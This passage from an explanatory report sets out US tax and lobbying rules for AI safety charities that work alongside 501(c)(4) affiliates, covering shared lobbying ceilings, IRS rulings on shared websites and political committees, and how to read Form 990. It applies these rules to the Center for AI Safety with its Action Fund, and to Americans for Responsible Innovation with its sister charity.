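In the second row, the six-month period before October 1 started on April 1, so the $80,000 the charity paid earlier does not count. A charity that spends $1 million a year would use up almost all of its grassroots allowance on the other $40,000. In the third row, the period started on June 1, after the charity had paid for everything, so none of it counts. The last row is $0 because later use never turns research into direct lobbying.

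If the report gave only the evidence for the bill, the June release would have to reach at least 50,000 people to protect the charity. A charity that normally sends its reports to a few hundred researchers and journalists would fall far short of that, so balanced research is easier for a (c)(4) to use.

Releasing the report also helps with the rule on discounts, which makes an exception for goods and services that a charity offers widely to the public for free or at a low price as part of its exempt work, if many unrelated people actually use them. The (c)(4) can download a public report like anyone else. But if the charity's researchers spend $15,000 of staff time on private talking points for the (c)(4)'s lobbyists, the charity should bill the (c)(4).

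If a foundation paid for the report, later lobbying by the (c)(4) will ordinarily not affect the foundation unless it made the grant mainly for lobbying, or knew or should have known that the charity was preparing the report mainly for that purpose. A grant proposal that promises "a report for the Action Fund's fall campaign" would be evidence against both the foundation and the charity.

### When two charities share one lobbying limit

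Some groups have more than one charity. For example, a (c)(4) might control both a research institute and a separate charity that trains journalists to cover AI. Regulation 56.4911-7 may require these charities to share one lobbying ceiling. Otherwise, a group could raise its total lobbying ceiling by founding more charities, since the ceiling is a higher percentage of a small budget than of a large one.

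Two organizations are affiliated under this rule if one can control what the other does about legislation, whether or not it uses that power. If a (c)(4) controls two charities, the charities are also affiliated with each other. The charities share a lobbying ceiling if they are affiliated for at least 30 days of the year and at least one has made the 501(h) election. Because the (c)(4) is not a member of their group, its own lobbying doesn't count against the shared ceiling, and the rule doesn't affect an ordinary pair, which has only one charity.

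Suppose each of the two charities spends $1 million a year, including $150,000 on direct lobbying. Separately, each would be $25,000 under its $175,000 ceiling. Together they spend $2 million, which gives them a shared ceiling of $250,000:

20% × $500,000 + 15% × $500,000 + 10% × $500,000 + 5% × $500,000 = $250,000

Their combined lobbying is $300,000, so they are $50,000 over the limit and owe $12,500 in tax. If both have made the election, each pays $6,250, because they spent the same amount on lobbying. If only one has, it pays the whole $12,500.

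A (c)(4) can control a charity through the charity's governing documents, for instance if they require the charity to follow the (c)(4)'s positions on bills, or through its board. The regulation presumes that the (c)(4) has control if its representatives are a majority of the charity's board, or if there are enough of them to form a quorum or prevent one. Fewer are enough if the bylaws let them block a decision, as three representatives could on a nine-member board that needs seven votes to take a position on a bill. However, shared directors do not create an affiliation if they make up less than 15 percent of the board, such as one director out of seven.

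The (c)(4)'s representatives on the charity's board include anyone it appoints and any charity director who is also a director, officer or paid executive of the (c)(4). If two of the research institute's seven directors sit on the (c)(4)'s board and two others are paid executives of the (c)(4), its representatives hold a majority. A group that wants separate ceilings has to count all four directors as representatives of the (c)(4).

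Two charities are also affiliated if one controls the other through a (c)(4), as when the research institute controls the (c)(4) and the (c)(4) controls the training charity. But two charities are not affiliated merely because each has a veto over the same (c)(4). In the regulation's example, three charities each appoint three of a fourth charity's nine directors, and any one of the three can block the fourth's decisions on legislation. Each is affiliated with the fourth, but not with the other two. By the same reasoning, two independent AI safety charities could found a (c)(4) together and keep separate ceilings, as long as the (c)(4) did not control either of them.

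## How the separation breaks down and how to check it

A charity and its (c)(4) can have separate articles, boards and bank accounts and still fail to stay separate in their daily work. This happens in four main ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| Failure | Evidence inside the pair | What an outsider may see |
|---|---|---|
| The (c)(4) doesn't pay its share of costs | Timesheets with no matching invoice, or invoices months overdue | Tax returns that report shared staff but no reimbursement |
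| Charity officials direct campaign work | Charity minutes, emails and calendars | An endorsement signed with a charity title |
| The two share a publication or website | Web contracts and page templates | The charity's logo above an endorsement |
| The charity times its work to help a campaign | Drafts and messages that mention the election | A charity report and a (c)(4) advertisement about the same candidate in the same week |

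Unpaid costs are the easiest subsidy to find from the inside, because a bookkeeper can compare the invoices with the timesheets and the cost-sharing agreement. That comparison would have caught the forgotten overhead in the earlier example of a (c)(4) that owed its charity $121,500 a year. Other subsidies never appear on an invoice, such as the benefits UT Law CLE warns about that push people to join both organizations. Suppose an AI safety charity gives its members free entry to a conference but accepts only members who also join the (c)(4). The (c)(4) should pay the charity for the free entry because it helps the (c)(4) recruit.

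The best evidence that charity officials directed a campaign would be an email from the charity's account with instructions for when the (c)(4) should run an advertisement, or charity minutes that record approval of the advertising budget.

Coordination near an election is harder to judge, because a charity is allowed to keep discussing AI policy during a campaign. Revenue Ruling 2007-41 (IRS, 2007) works through 21 situations and lists signs that a statement about an issue is really about a candidate. The signs include naming a candidate, approving or disapproving of the candidate's position, mentioning voting, and coming out just before the election on an issue that divides the candidates. It helps the charity if the statement belongs to a regular series or responds to some other event, such as a vote on a bill.

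Acts that are acceptable on their own can together amount to campaign intervention. For example, a charity that reviews AI bills every quarter can probably note safely in its October issue that Senator Jones voted against the testing bill in September. Emailing that issue only to voters in Jones's state while the charity's (c)(4) is running advertisements against Jones there would be much riskier.

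### The ruling on a shared website

In February 2009 the IRS released Technical Advice Memorandum 200908050, about a charity that shared a website with its (c)(4). The IRS did not name the organizations. The law firm Caplin & Drysdale described the memorandum in detail in *IRS Articulates New Standards for Nonprofit Websites* (2009).

The charity was apparently a local chapter of a national group. It controlled the (c)(4) through shared directors and a close working relationship. The two shared an office and employees, and the (c)(4) paid its part under a cost-sharing agreement.

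The (c)(4) had its own website for several years, but the site kept having technical trouble, and the organizations' web providers advised moving its pages to the charity's site. Managers knew that many similar pairs shared a site, and they got legal advice on running one. They gave the (c)(4) a separate set of pages with its own logo and address, and the (c)(4) paid for its part of the site.

Some of those pages carried candidate questionnaires and endorsements. They also carried the charity's banner, logo, links and copyright notice, which the site's operator required on every page. A reader who clicked "About Us" on a (c)(4) page got a description of the charity.

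The IRS found the (c)(4)'s pages "virtually indistinguishable" from the rest of the site and concluded that the charity itself had distributed the endorsements. It relied on Revenue Ruling 2007-41, which treats a statement on a charity's website like one the charity prints or broadcasts. The (c)(4)'s payments didn't change that conclusion, just as repaying a charity doesn't excuse its president's endorsement in its newsletter.

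The charity was found to have broken the ban on campaign intervention. The published accounts mention no tax or loss of exemption.

Caplin & Drysdale objected that the IRS had applied a subjective "look and feel" test, when the only question under *Regan* is whether the charity subsidized the (c)(4). Marcus Owens, a lawyer at the firm who had once headed the IRS's tax-exempt division, asked what would then stop the IRS from banning shared offices (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *IRS Says Charity Web Site Crossed Line Into Prohibited Activity*, 2009).

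But a web page's appearance does seem relevant. Visitors who see an endorsement under a charity's banner will reasonably assume the endorsement is the charity's, whoever paid for the page. A shared office doesn't create that impression, so the ruling need not have the consequences Owens feared. His objection about the lack of clear limits is stronger, since the IRS did not explain how different the pages would have had to look.

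In *Shared Website Is Prohibited Political Intervention by 501(c)(3) Exempt Organization* (2009), the law firm Wiley Rein advised charities to review how their pages look. A second website is safer for a (c)(4) that endorses candidates, and it costs little today.

### Links between the two websites

Separate websites can still link to each other. In July 2008, the IRS directed its examiners to consider the context of a link and the number of clicks between the charity's site and the campaign material (Ramirez 2008, *Political Campaign Activity on the Internet*).

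She made an exception for affiliates, saying the IRS would not "at this time" pursue cases about a link from a charity's website to the home page of its related (c)(4). She based this on Justice Blackmun's concurrence in *Regan*, which stressed the formal separation between the two.

The policy covers only links to the (c)(4)'s home page, so it does not protect a charity that links directly to the (c)(4)'s endorsements. Alliance for Justice's *FAQ Influencing Public Policy in the Digital Age* (2024) adds that it is unclear how long the policy will last, or whether it applies when the home page lists endorsements. The cautious choice is to link to a home page that lists no endorsements and label the link as leading to a separate organization.

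Ramirez also described a danger that involves no link, in which a charity takes a position on an issue and separately publishes the candidates' positions on it. If an AI safety charity argues on one page that Congress must require outside testing, and lists on another which candidates agree, readers can combine the two into an endorsement. This can be campaign intervention even if one of the two appears only in print.

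### The ruling on a charity's subsidiary

The hospital charity in the 2020 private ruling had promised many of the usual safeguards (IRS, *Operation of PAC by Nonprofit's Sub Is Campaign Intervention*, 2020). The charity was the parent of a health care system and the sole owner of a for-profit company. It elected the company's directors and could veto its budgets. The company planned to set up a political committee that would ask employees across the system for money and spend it on candidates.

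The company and the committee would have their own bank accounts, letterheads and tax returns. The charity's board would pass a resolution barring itself from taking any part in the committee, and the charity's staff would not act for the committee in their charity roles. An outside firm would help with fundraising. The company would reimburse the charity for its costs and pay market price for a list of employees.

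The list was one of the main problems. Election law limits whom such a committee may ask for money and how often, so the charity would have had to compile a special list and keep it up to date. The IRS compared this with two situations in Revenue Ruling 2007-41:

- A museum regularly rents its hall to the public and charges a candidate the standard fee. It has not intervened in the campaign.
- A theater that has never rented out its mailing list rents it to one candidate at a fair price and refuses the others. It has intervened.

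The hospital's list resembled the theater's, because its only purpose was to raise campaign money.

The other problem was that the charity's own employees would do the fundraising. The IRS called this work "inseparable" from the charity's operations, even with full repayment.

The IRS ruled against the charity on all three of its questions. It found that the committee's operation and the services the charity supplied would both be campaign intervention by the charity. The agreement would also make the charity serve private interests, a ground that does not depend on the campaign ban. The IRS did not decide whether that private benefit alone was large enough to end the exemption. There was no violation to penalize because the charity had asked in advance.

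The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) reported that the denial surprised the field because large charities routinely share resources, directors and employees with their affiliates. According to JD Supra, the IRS had been more lenient with a hospital charity in 2011, but that charity planned a payroll deduction through which employees could give to any political organization. The 2020 charity planned to prepare its list for one committee.

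A pair that works on AI policy could make the same mistake. If the charity lists its supporters by congressional district so that the (c)(4) can promote the candidates it endorses, the work has no charitable use, and the (c)(4) should build the list itself.

### Penalties

Congress added section 4955, the tax on a charity's campaign spending, in 1987. Suppose a charity pays $300,000 for one advertisement supporting a candidate, and its managers knowingly approve it.

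| | First tax | Further tax if nobody corrects the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 10%, or $30,000 | 100%, or $300,000 |
| Managers | 2.5%, or $7,500, capped at $5,000 | 50%, or $150,000, capped at $10,000 |

The caps apply to each expenditure, and the managers share liability for the tax. The IRS can waive the first tax if the charity corrects the mistake and the spending was not willful and flagrant. If it was flagrant, the IRS can demand the tax immediately and ask a court to stop the charity from doing more spending of this kind.

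The charity can also lose its exemption. If a charity without the 501(h) election loses its exemption for lobbying, it generally also owes 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knew the risk can owe another 5 percent.

In the past, the IRS seldom revoked a charity's exemption over campaign work. In a letter, the IRS (2008) reported that since 2004 it had examined fewer than half of the allegations it received. It found campaign intervention at more than two-thirds of the charities it did examine, mostly warned them not to do it again, and proposed revocation "only in a few egregious cases". A charity that corrected a single mistake could reasonably expect a warning then, but the law does not entitle it to one.

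### Checking a pair from Form 990

Anyone can read both organizations' annual returns, which the IRS publishes online. The full Form 990 is the most useful. Small organizations can file the shorter Form 990-EZ, which has no Schedule R.

The first page gives the organization's website. UT Law CLE advises a group without a site of its own not to list its affiliate's, so a (c)(4) that gives the charity's address is already a small warning sign. The other checks are:

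| Part of the return | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Part IV, line 34 | Whether the organization has any related organization |
| Part IV, line 36 | Whether a charity transferred anything to a related noncharity |
| Part VI, line 1 | The number of voting directors, and how many are independent |
| Part VII | Directors' and officers' names, weekly hours, and pay from this organization and related ones |
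| Part XII, line 2 | Whether an independent accountant audited the accounts, separately or together with an affiliate's |
| Schedule C | Campaign activity and lobbying |
| Schedule R | The related organizations and their dealings with each other |

A "no" on line 34 of Part IV does not rule out a pair. Two nonprofits are generally related if one can replace most of the other's directors, or if enough of the same people serve both. In the earlier example, the two are related because three of the charity's seven directors held three of the (c)(4)'s five seats, a majority. If only two people sat on both boards and neither organization could appoint the other's directors, both might truthfully answer "no", even with the same executive director.

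A "yes" on line 36 does not prove a subsidy either, since it can cover services for which the (c)(4) paid in full.

To measure the overlap between the two boards, a reader has to compare the directors' names in Part VII of each organization's Form 990. The number of independent directors in Part VI doesn't measure it, because someone who sits unpaid on both boards can count as independent on each. The totals in the two parts may differ, since Part VI counts the directors at the end of the year and Part VII names everyone who served during it.

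Part VII also gives some indication of who pays shared executives. If a president works 30 hours a week for the charity and 10 for the (c)(4), and the charity pays her whole salary of $240,000, the (c)(4) should repay the charity about $60,000, plus benefits and overhead. The (c)(4)'s return may list the same $240,000 as pay from a related organization, so adding the two figures would count her salary twice.

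A combined audit reported in **Part XII** suggests that one organization controls the other under accounting rules. The audited statements may show how much the (c)(4) owed the charity at the end of the year. They are not part of the return, but some groups and state charity regulators publish them.

A charity should report no campaign activity on Schedule C. If it owed the section 4955 tax, Part I-B shows the amount and whether it corrected the mistake. If it made the 501(h) election, Part II-A shows its direct and grassroots lobbying spending, its limits, and four years of figures. Any subsidy to the (c)(4) that counts as lobbying belongs in these totals. The (c)(4) reports its own campaign spending in Part I-C. It usually doesn't have to report its total lobbying on Schedule C, so a reader also needs the lobbying reports it files with Congress.

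Part II of Schedule R lists each related exempt organization and any organization that directly controls it. Part V has yes-or-no questions about particular dealings, including grants, loans, shared employees, shared facilities or mailing lists, and reimbursements. A charity that bills its (c)(4) properly would normally answer "yes" to sharing employees and to receiving reimbursement.

If a Form 990 reports shared employees but no reimbursement, the (c)(4) may be getting free labor. An innocent explanation is that each organization employs the same people and pays them for the hours they work for it. Part VII of the form can help tell the two apart, at least for senior staff, by showing whether both organizations paid them.

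Amounts appear further down in Part V, but generally only when one type of transaction with an affiliate exceeds $50,000 in the year. A $121,500 reimbursement should therefore appear there, but the amounts exchanged by a very small pair might never appear.

### What the return cannot show

Form 990 does not include the cost-sharing agreement, the timesheets or the invoices. If a charity reports a reimbursement of $60,000, a reader cannot tell whether it should have been $160,000. The return also does not show who chose the (c)(4)'s candidates, whose logo was on the endorsement or why a report came out in October.

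The tax return also arrives late. With an extension, an organization that uses the calendar year can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, a year after the election. Website archives and the dates of advertisements are better sources for campaign work. A reader can save a copy of any page that shows a charity's branding beside an endorsement.

Paired organizations must let the public see their recent tax returns and any application for exemption, but they don't have to disclose the agreement between them or their timesheets. Before giving, a large donor can ask for a copy of the agreement, the last four invoices with proof of payment, and the name of the person who supervises campaign work, all of which a pair with good records can provide in an afternoon.

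### IRS enforcement in 2025 and 2026

*IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (Marquez, 2026), written for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes the IRS's three main tools. In a compliance check, the IRS reviews the forms a nonprofit has filed. Campaign work or excessive lobbying may prompt an audit, in which the IRS can examine the books and question staff. In a criminal investigation, it looks for offenses such as false statements to the IRS. Audits and criminal investigations of nonprofits are relatively rare.

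*IRS gives tax-exempt groups closer scrutiny* (Cohn 2026) reported in June 2026 that IRS officials were also working with whistleblowers to increase compliance among exempt organizations. A former employee of paired organizations may have the timesheets and emails that the public return omits.

Other recent enforcement has been more political. In September 2025 President Trump signed a directive on domestic terrorism that led to IRS investigations of left-wing groups. *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups* (Walker, 2026) describes an internal IRS memo that *The New York Times* obtained. The memo describes joint work with the FBI on protests outside an immigration jail in Newark, including a review of protesters' Venmo records and of organizations that officials believed were funding them. It does not identify the groups under investigation or explain why the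 IRS opened the cases.

None of this concerns charities that lend staff to a (c)(4), so it is weak evidence that the IRS is examining paired organizations more closely. It still gives those organizations a reason to keep better records. Marquez notes that lawmakers and nonprofit leaders fear politicized investigations, and an unpaid invoice or a shared web page would give a hostile official a legitimate reason to open one.

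### Formal challenges to AI safety pairs

Recent news coverage mentions no complaint to the IRS that an AI safety charity subsidized or directed its (c)(4). This is only mildly reassuring, because people can complain privately and the IRS keeps complaints confidential.

Some critics of AI safety groups have focused on the groups' donors instead. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a *Washington Examiner* investigation published in September 2026, criticizes organizations that warn about AI for having backing from Anthropic's allies.

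In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding them, and both groups denied that he was behind their work. A group can have unpopular donors and still keep its charity and (c)(4) properly separate.

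## The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started as a charity in San Francisco in April 2022. In July 2023 it gained a (c)(4) affiliate, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher and the charity's president, also became the Action Fund's unpaid president. Both organizations file the full Form 990, so outsiders can see much of their finances and governance. Several answers on the Action Fund's 2024 return are hard to reconcile, but each has at least one innocent explanation.

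### How they divide the work

The charity does research and supports other researchers. Its technical work develops benchmarks and methods for making AI safer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Research Projects*, it avoids work that improves safety only by making a model more capable in general. According to the center's *Compute Cluster*, the charity also gives safety researchers free access to 80 A100 GPUs, which are powerful chips for running AI models. Few researchers outside industry could afford them.

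The charity also works to draw more people into AI safety research, which it calls field-building. In its first year it held a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, that attracted more than 140 papers. It also ran a competition to detect trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model), which received over 1,200 entries, and started a fellowship for philosophers, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. In 2023 it worked on a textbook, offered student scholarships and hosted workshops on law and AI safety, according to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* still lists workshops, competitions and fellowships. None of this work is lobbying, so tax-deductible gifts can fund all of it.

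The Action Fund does the lobbying. In September 2023 it registered to lobby Congress and hired Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, to run it. It says its priorities now include American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware and preventing malicious uses of AI.

The two organizations' work partly overlaps. The Action Fund's returns also list policy research, workshops and conferences, and the charity paid a policy lead $213,000 in 2024, according to Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three initiatives to mobilize public voices on AI safety, including people in the music industry. Such a campaign is grassroots lobbying only if it promotes specific legislation.

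The two organizations also describe their aims differently now. On its 2023 and 2024 returns, the Action Fund said it promoted policies to reduce "societal-scale risks" from AI, a phrase the charity also uses. On its website, the Action Fund now puts American leadership in AI and national security first. It may have changed how it presents itself rather than its purpose, since it still mentions reducing global-scale risk when it asks for donations.

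### The Action Fund and SB 1047

In 2024 the Action Fund co-sponsored California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that helps draft and promote it, while a legislator introduces it. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow plans for preventing catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

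Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists the Action Fund as a co-sponsor alongside Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. But the evidence it cites credits the "Center for AI Safety", which is the charity's name. The site's automated fact-check marked the claim about the Action Fund as confirmed despite the different name.

The return is better evidence that the Action Fund was the sponsor, because the Action Fund's executive director signed it and it describes the organization's own work. The mix-up shows how easily outsiders can credit a charity with its affiliate's lobbying when their names are similar. Sponsoring a bill is direct lobbying, so if CAIS's own staff worked on SB 1047, the charity would have to count the cost as lobbying or charge the Action Fund for it. A (c)(4) that sponsors a bill can prevent some confusion by asking legislators to use its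 full name in bill documents.

The return does not show how much the Action Fund spent on SB 1047. Its legal fees rose from $16,415 in 2023 to $476,914 in 2024, and it classed nearly all of the 2024 amount as program spending rather than administration. Drafting and defending a long technical bill could explain these figures, but work on federal legislation could too.

### Money and staff

The 2023 column below comes from Intellispect's summary of the Action Fund's first return, which covers less than half a year. The 2024 column comes from Siviq, which reproduces the fields of the electronic return.

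| Action Fund | July–December 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Surplus | $579,731 | $1,182,391 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll tax | $106,636 | $570,202 |
| Outside lobbyists | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $0 | $765,098 |
| Office space | $0 | $17,540 |

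In 2024 the Action Fund spent three times as much on outside lobbyists, lawyers and other contractors as on its own staff. This let it do a lot of work in the year of SB 1047 without hiring people it might not need afterward. It ended the year with $1.89 million in cash, enough for about nine months at the same spending rate. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, had little more than a month's cash left in May 2025.

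The largest expense was $765,098 in "other" fees, or 32 percent of all expenses. An organization is supposed to itemize these fees on Schedule O of Form 990 if they exceed 10 percent of its expenses. Siviq's copy of Schedule O has no such list, so it's unclear whether the money paid for research, public relations or something else.

The Action Fund spent $501,237 on outside lobbyists, 21 percent of its spending. Its total lobbying spending was probably higher, since employees lobby too and some of the legal work may have served the same purpose. As a 501(c)(4), it did not have to report that total.

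The charity might have been large enough to pay those lobbyists itself. It took in $10.2 million in 2024, almost three times as much as the Action Fund. If it had spent all of that on its exempt purposes and made the 501(h) election, its lobbying ceiling would have been:

$225,000 on the first $1.5 million + 5% × $8.7 million = $660,000

That covers the outside lobbyists with $158,763 to spare. But if the Action Fund's employees also spent half their time lobbying, that would add about $285,000 in staff costs and put the total over the ceiling, leaving the charity no allowance for its own lobbying.

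The charity's growth was less sudden. In 2022 it raised $6,660,060, spent $816,760 and had five employees. By the end of 2024 it had assets of $12.6 million, and its highest salary had risen from $221,000 to $321,000 in a year. Lucido lists its total expenses for 2024 as $0, which must be a gap in the data, because the same page lists seven people who together earned more than $1.3 million.

### Who pays for each

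Good Ventures, a private foundation, is the charity's largest recorded funder. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants to the charity, drawn from other organizations' tax filings for 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million of this in two grants, both in 2023, so the recorded grants can account for at most about $3.8 million of the charity's 2024 revenue. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $333,333 that year. The rest of the 2024 revenue may have come from individuals, whose gifts do not appear in such filings.

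Foundation money like this can pay for the research, the fellowships and the cluster, while other donors pay for the Action Fund's lobbying.

The public version of the Action Fund's return withholds its donors' names, as the law allows. The return shows no contributions from related organizations, but this does not rule out a grant from CAIS, because the Action Fund reported having no related organizations and would have counted such a grant with its other contributions. If CAIS gave the Action Fund more than $5,000, Schedule I of CAIS's own return would list the grant. That listing would not prove that CAIS subsidized lobbying, since CAIS could have restricted the money to a research project.

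### A board of two

The Action Fund's first return lists Krovi, Hendrycks, Bri Treece (the secretary), and two successive treasurers as directors, with no more than four serving at once. Treece, whom Cause IQ lists as the charity's chief operating officer, worked 15 hours a week for the Action Fund without pay from it. She may have volunteered, but if the charity paid her for those hours, the Action Fund should have reimbursed it.

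By the end of 2024 the board had only two voting directors, one of them independent. The return names three people who served as directors, officers or highly paid employees during the year:

| Name | Position | Hours a week | Pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varun Krovi | Executive director | 40 | $293,975 |
| Nathan Calvin | Senior policy counsel | 40 | $132,280 |
| Dan Hendrycks | President | 5 | $0 |

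Siviq's data do not identify the two directors. Under the form's rules, an organization's paid employees do not count as independent, which excludes Krovi and Calvin. If the return is accurate, Hendrycks must have been the independent director. The other director was probably Krovi, who had also been a director in 2023.

The Action Fund could count Hendrycks as an independent director only because it reported having no related organization. Under the form's rules, a director is not independent if a related organization employs him for pay. The charity paid its executive director $321,000 in 2024, and Cause IQ gives Hendrycks that title. If the two organizations were related, the Action Fund would have had no independent director, and it would have had to report his pay and hours at the charity, which its return lists as zero.

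Either way, the Action Fund's small board makes it hard to approve dealings between the two organizations. If they negotiate a cost-sharing agreement, Hendrycks should recuse himself because he leads both, but the only other director is a paid Action Fund employee who works under him. The charity's board may have independent members who can review the terms, but the Action Fund's board has none.

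Executive pay raises a similar problem. The Action Fund states on its return that market data and "written approval by a disinterested board" determine whether pay is reasonable. If Krovi is a director, only Hendrycks is left to approve Krovi's pay. The Action Fund said it negotiated Krovi's contract at arm's length in September 2023, before he had any influence over the organization. Adding two or three outside directors would still give it more people who could approve a raise or a payment to the charity.

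### No related organization, but a consolidated audit

On its 2024 return, the Action Fund answered "no" when asked whether it was related to any other organization. It also reported that an independent accountant had audited its accounts on a consolidated basis, which normally means the audit also covered an organization that it controls or that controls it. The return does not name the other organization. CAIS is the obvious candidate, but confirming this would require the audited statements.

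Both answers could be correct, since sharing a president does not by itself make two nonprofits related for tax purposes. The Action Fund reported that nobody outside its board could appoint its directors or overrule their decisions. If Hendrycks was the only director with a position at the charity, he held one of its two board seats, short of the majority that would have made the two organizations related. Accountants can also prepare combined statements for organizations under common management. Form 990 has no box for "combined", so a preparer might have ticked "consolidated" as the closest choice.

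The "no" could also be a mistake. Two other answers on the same return look doubtful:

- The Action Fund reported that no contractor received more than $100,000. But it spent $1.74 million on lobbyists, lawyers and other outside services. Even if all its unpaid bills at the end of the year were for this work, it would have needed at least 17 contractors to keep each one at or below $100,000.
- It answered "no" when asked whether it had solicited gifts that were not deductible. Yet it raised $3.5 million in such gifts and spent $25,176 on fundraising. Perhaps it approached only a few donors and thought the question did not apply.

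A third possibility is that the auditor examined the Action Fund separately and "consolidated" was the mistake. The audited revenue and expenses on Schedule D equal the Action Fund's own figures plus the value of some donated services, with nothing from a second organization. However, the Action Fund also answered "no" to a question about a separate audit and "yes" to one about a consolidated audit, so the preparer would have had to repeat the mistake. A consolidated audit could also produce matching figures, because consolidated statements can show each organization in its own column.

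Since Siviq reproduces the electronic return, these oddities are probably in the original. If Schedule R of the charity's 2024 return names the Action Fund as a related organization, either that return or the Action Fund's is wrong. If the charity also answered "no", the board-size explanation becomes more likely. Neither result would show whether the charity subsidized the Action Fund, which depends on who paid for what.

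Some database labels can mislead readers on this point. Intellispect and Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* both call the Action Fund "independent", which Intellispect explains means only that it does not belong to a larger national or regional group. Cause IQ also shows a California status from January 2025 that reads "May Not Operate or Solicit for Charitable Purposes". The most likely reason is that the Action Fund is not a charity and California did not have it registered as one, rather than that it was penalized. The same record classes it as "Mutual Benefit" and gives it no charity registration number.

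### The $98,798 in donated services

Schedule D of the Action Fund's 2024 return reports $98,798 in donated services or use of facilities, about 4 percent of the organization's audited expenses. Form 990 excludes such gifts from revenue and expenses, while audited accounts include them in both. The return does not identify the donor or describe what the Action Fund received.

Several explanations fit:

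- **A law firm worked for free.** Accounting rules generally count donated time if it requires specialist skills that the organization would otherwise have to buy. The Action Fund was a heavy user of legal services that year.
- **Someone provided office space.** The Action Fund spent only $17,540 on space for four employees, or about $365 a month for each. That is very little for San Francisco or Washington, although some of them may have worked from home.
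- **An affiliate lent staff or space without charging for it.** Audited accounts include the time of an affiliate's staff even if the work takes no special skill.

The figure may also combine gifts from several donors. Nothing in the return favors the charity over a law firm or a landlord.

If the charity did provide the full $98,798, that alone would not break any rule. But unless the charity had restricted its support to a non-lobbying project, it would have to count the whole amount as its own lobbying, because the Action Fund paid outside lobbyists about five times that much.

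A charity that spends $5 million a year and has made the 501(h) election may spend up to $400,000 on lobbying, including up to $100,000 on grassroots lobbying. The $98,798 in donated services would fit under even the grassroots limit, and the charity would owe no tax if it spent no more than $1,202 on other grassroots lobbying. It would still have to report the donated services.

Readers can check this against the charity's 2024 Schedule C, where Part II-A shows its total lobbying if it made the election. A total below $98,798 would mean that the charity did not donate all of the services, restricted them to other work, or failed to count them. A higher total would not prove that the charity was the donor, since it may have lobbied on its own account. Readers are more likely to find a direct answer in the notes to the audited statements, because accounting rules require nonprofits to describe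 the kinds of donated services and property they receive.

### A shared name and web address

The Action Fund listed the charity's website as its own on both returns, which UT Law CLE's checklist advises affiliates not to do. It does have separate pages on a subdomain of the charity's address, and these identify it as a 501(c)(4). In 2023 it also listed the same San Francisco building and floor that the charity had listed a year earlier. Its 2024 return listed a suite in another building on the same street.

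The website arrangement resembles the one in the IRS's 2009 ruling on a shared site, but the violation there was that candidate endorsements appeared under a charity's banner. The Action Fund reported no campaign activity in 2024. If it decides to endorse candidates, it should first move to its own web address.

The Center for AI Safety's published rules would help keep it separate from the Action Fund if it applies them to its affiliate. The charity promises in its *Privacy Policy* not to share donor information with other organizations or exchange users' names. Taken literally, that prevents the Action Fund from renting the charity's mailing list even at a fair price, so it has to find its own supporters. The website's terms also require written permission to use the charity's logos or trademarks. The Action Fund uses the charity's name, so the two should have a written license.

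### Present leadership and the next returns

In November 2026 the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page listed only Krovi, as executive director. The organization had four employees in 2024, so it may have shrunk since then, or the page may omit other staff. The page does not mention Hendrycks, and the 2024 return is the latest public record of him as president.

The Action Fund has filed its tax returns close to the deadline. It signed its 2024 return on November 17, 2025, the last day of the extension. With the same extension, its 2025 return was due on November 16, 2026. Cause IQ posted figures from the 2023 return about eight weeks after the IRS received it, so the 2025 figures may become public in January 2027. They will show how much the Action Fund spent on lobbyists and lawyers in the first full year after the veto of SB 1047.

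## Americans for Responsible Innovation and other pairs

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a (c)(4) in Washington that lobbies on AI policy. Its sister charity is the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). ARI came first, by a few months at most, whereas the Center for AI Safety started with its charity.

Former congressman Brad Carson and entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. The first tax year of the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) began on January 10, 2024, two months before Carson and Gastfriend (2024) introduced ARI to the public in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*. The IRS recognized CRI as a public charity in July 2024, according to Holdings' *Center For Responsible Innovation Ltd*.

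The founders formed both organizations at the start and so avoided the trouble that the Center for AI Policy had in 2025, when it needed money from a new charity that the IRS had not yet approved. ARI had spent only $23,064 by the end of 2023 and had no employees, according to Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, so it could wait for IRS approval.

### How ARI and CRI divide the work

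The Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI)'s *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, on the Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) website, describes how the two organizations divide their work. ARI does "lobbying, advocacy, and political activities", while CRI does policy research, education and what the two call issue promotion. They may share resources to the extent allowed by the IRS and "a formal legal agreement between the two entities". Each uses the donations it receives only for its own activities.

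ARI discloses more than most pairs do, but it doesn't publish the agreement between the two organizations. Donors can't see how they divide costs or how soon one has to repay the other.

Outsiders can still mix them up. Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026) reverses their roles by calling CRI the "advocacy affiliate" of ARI.

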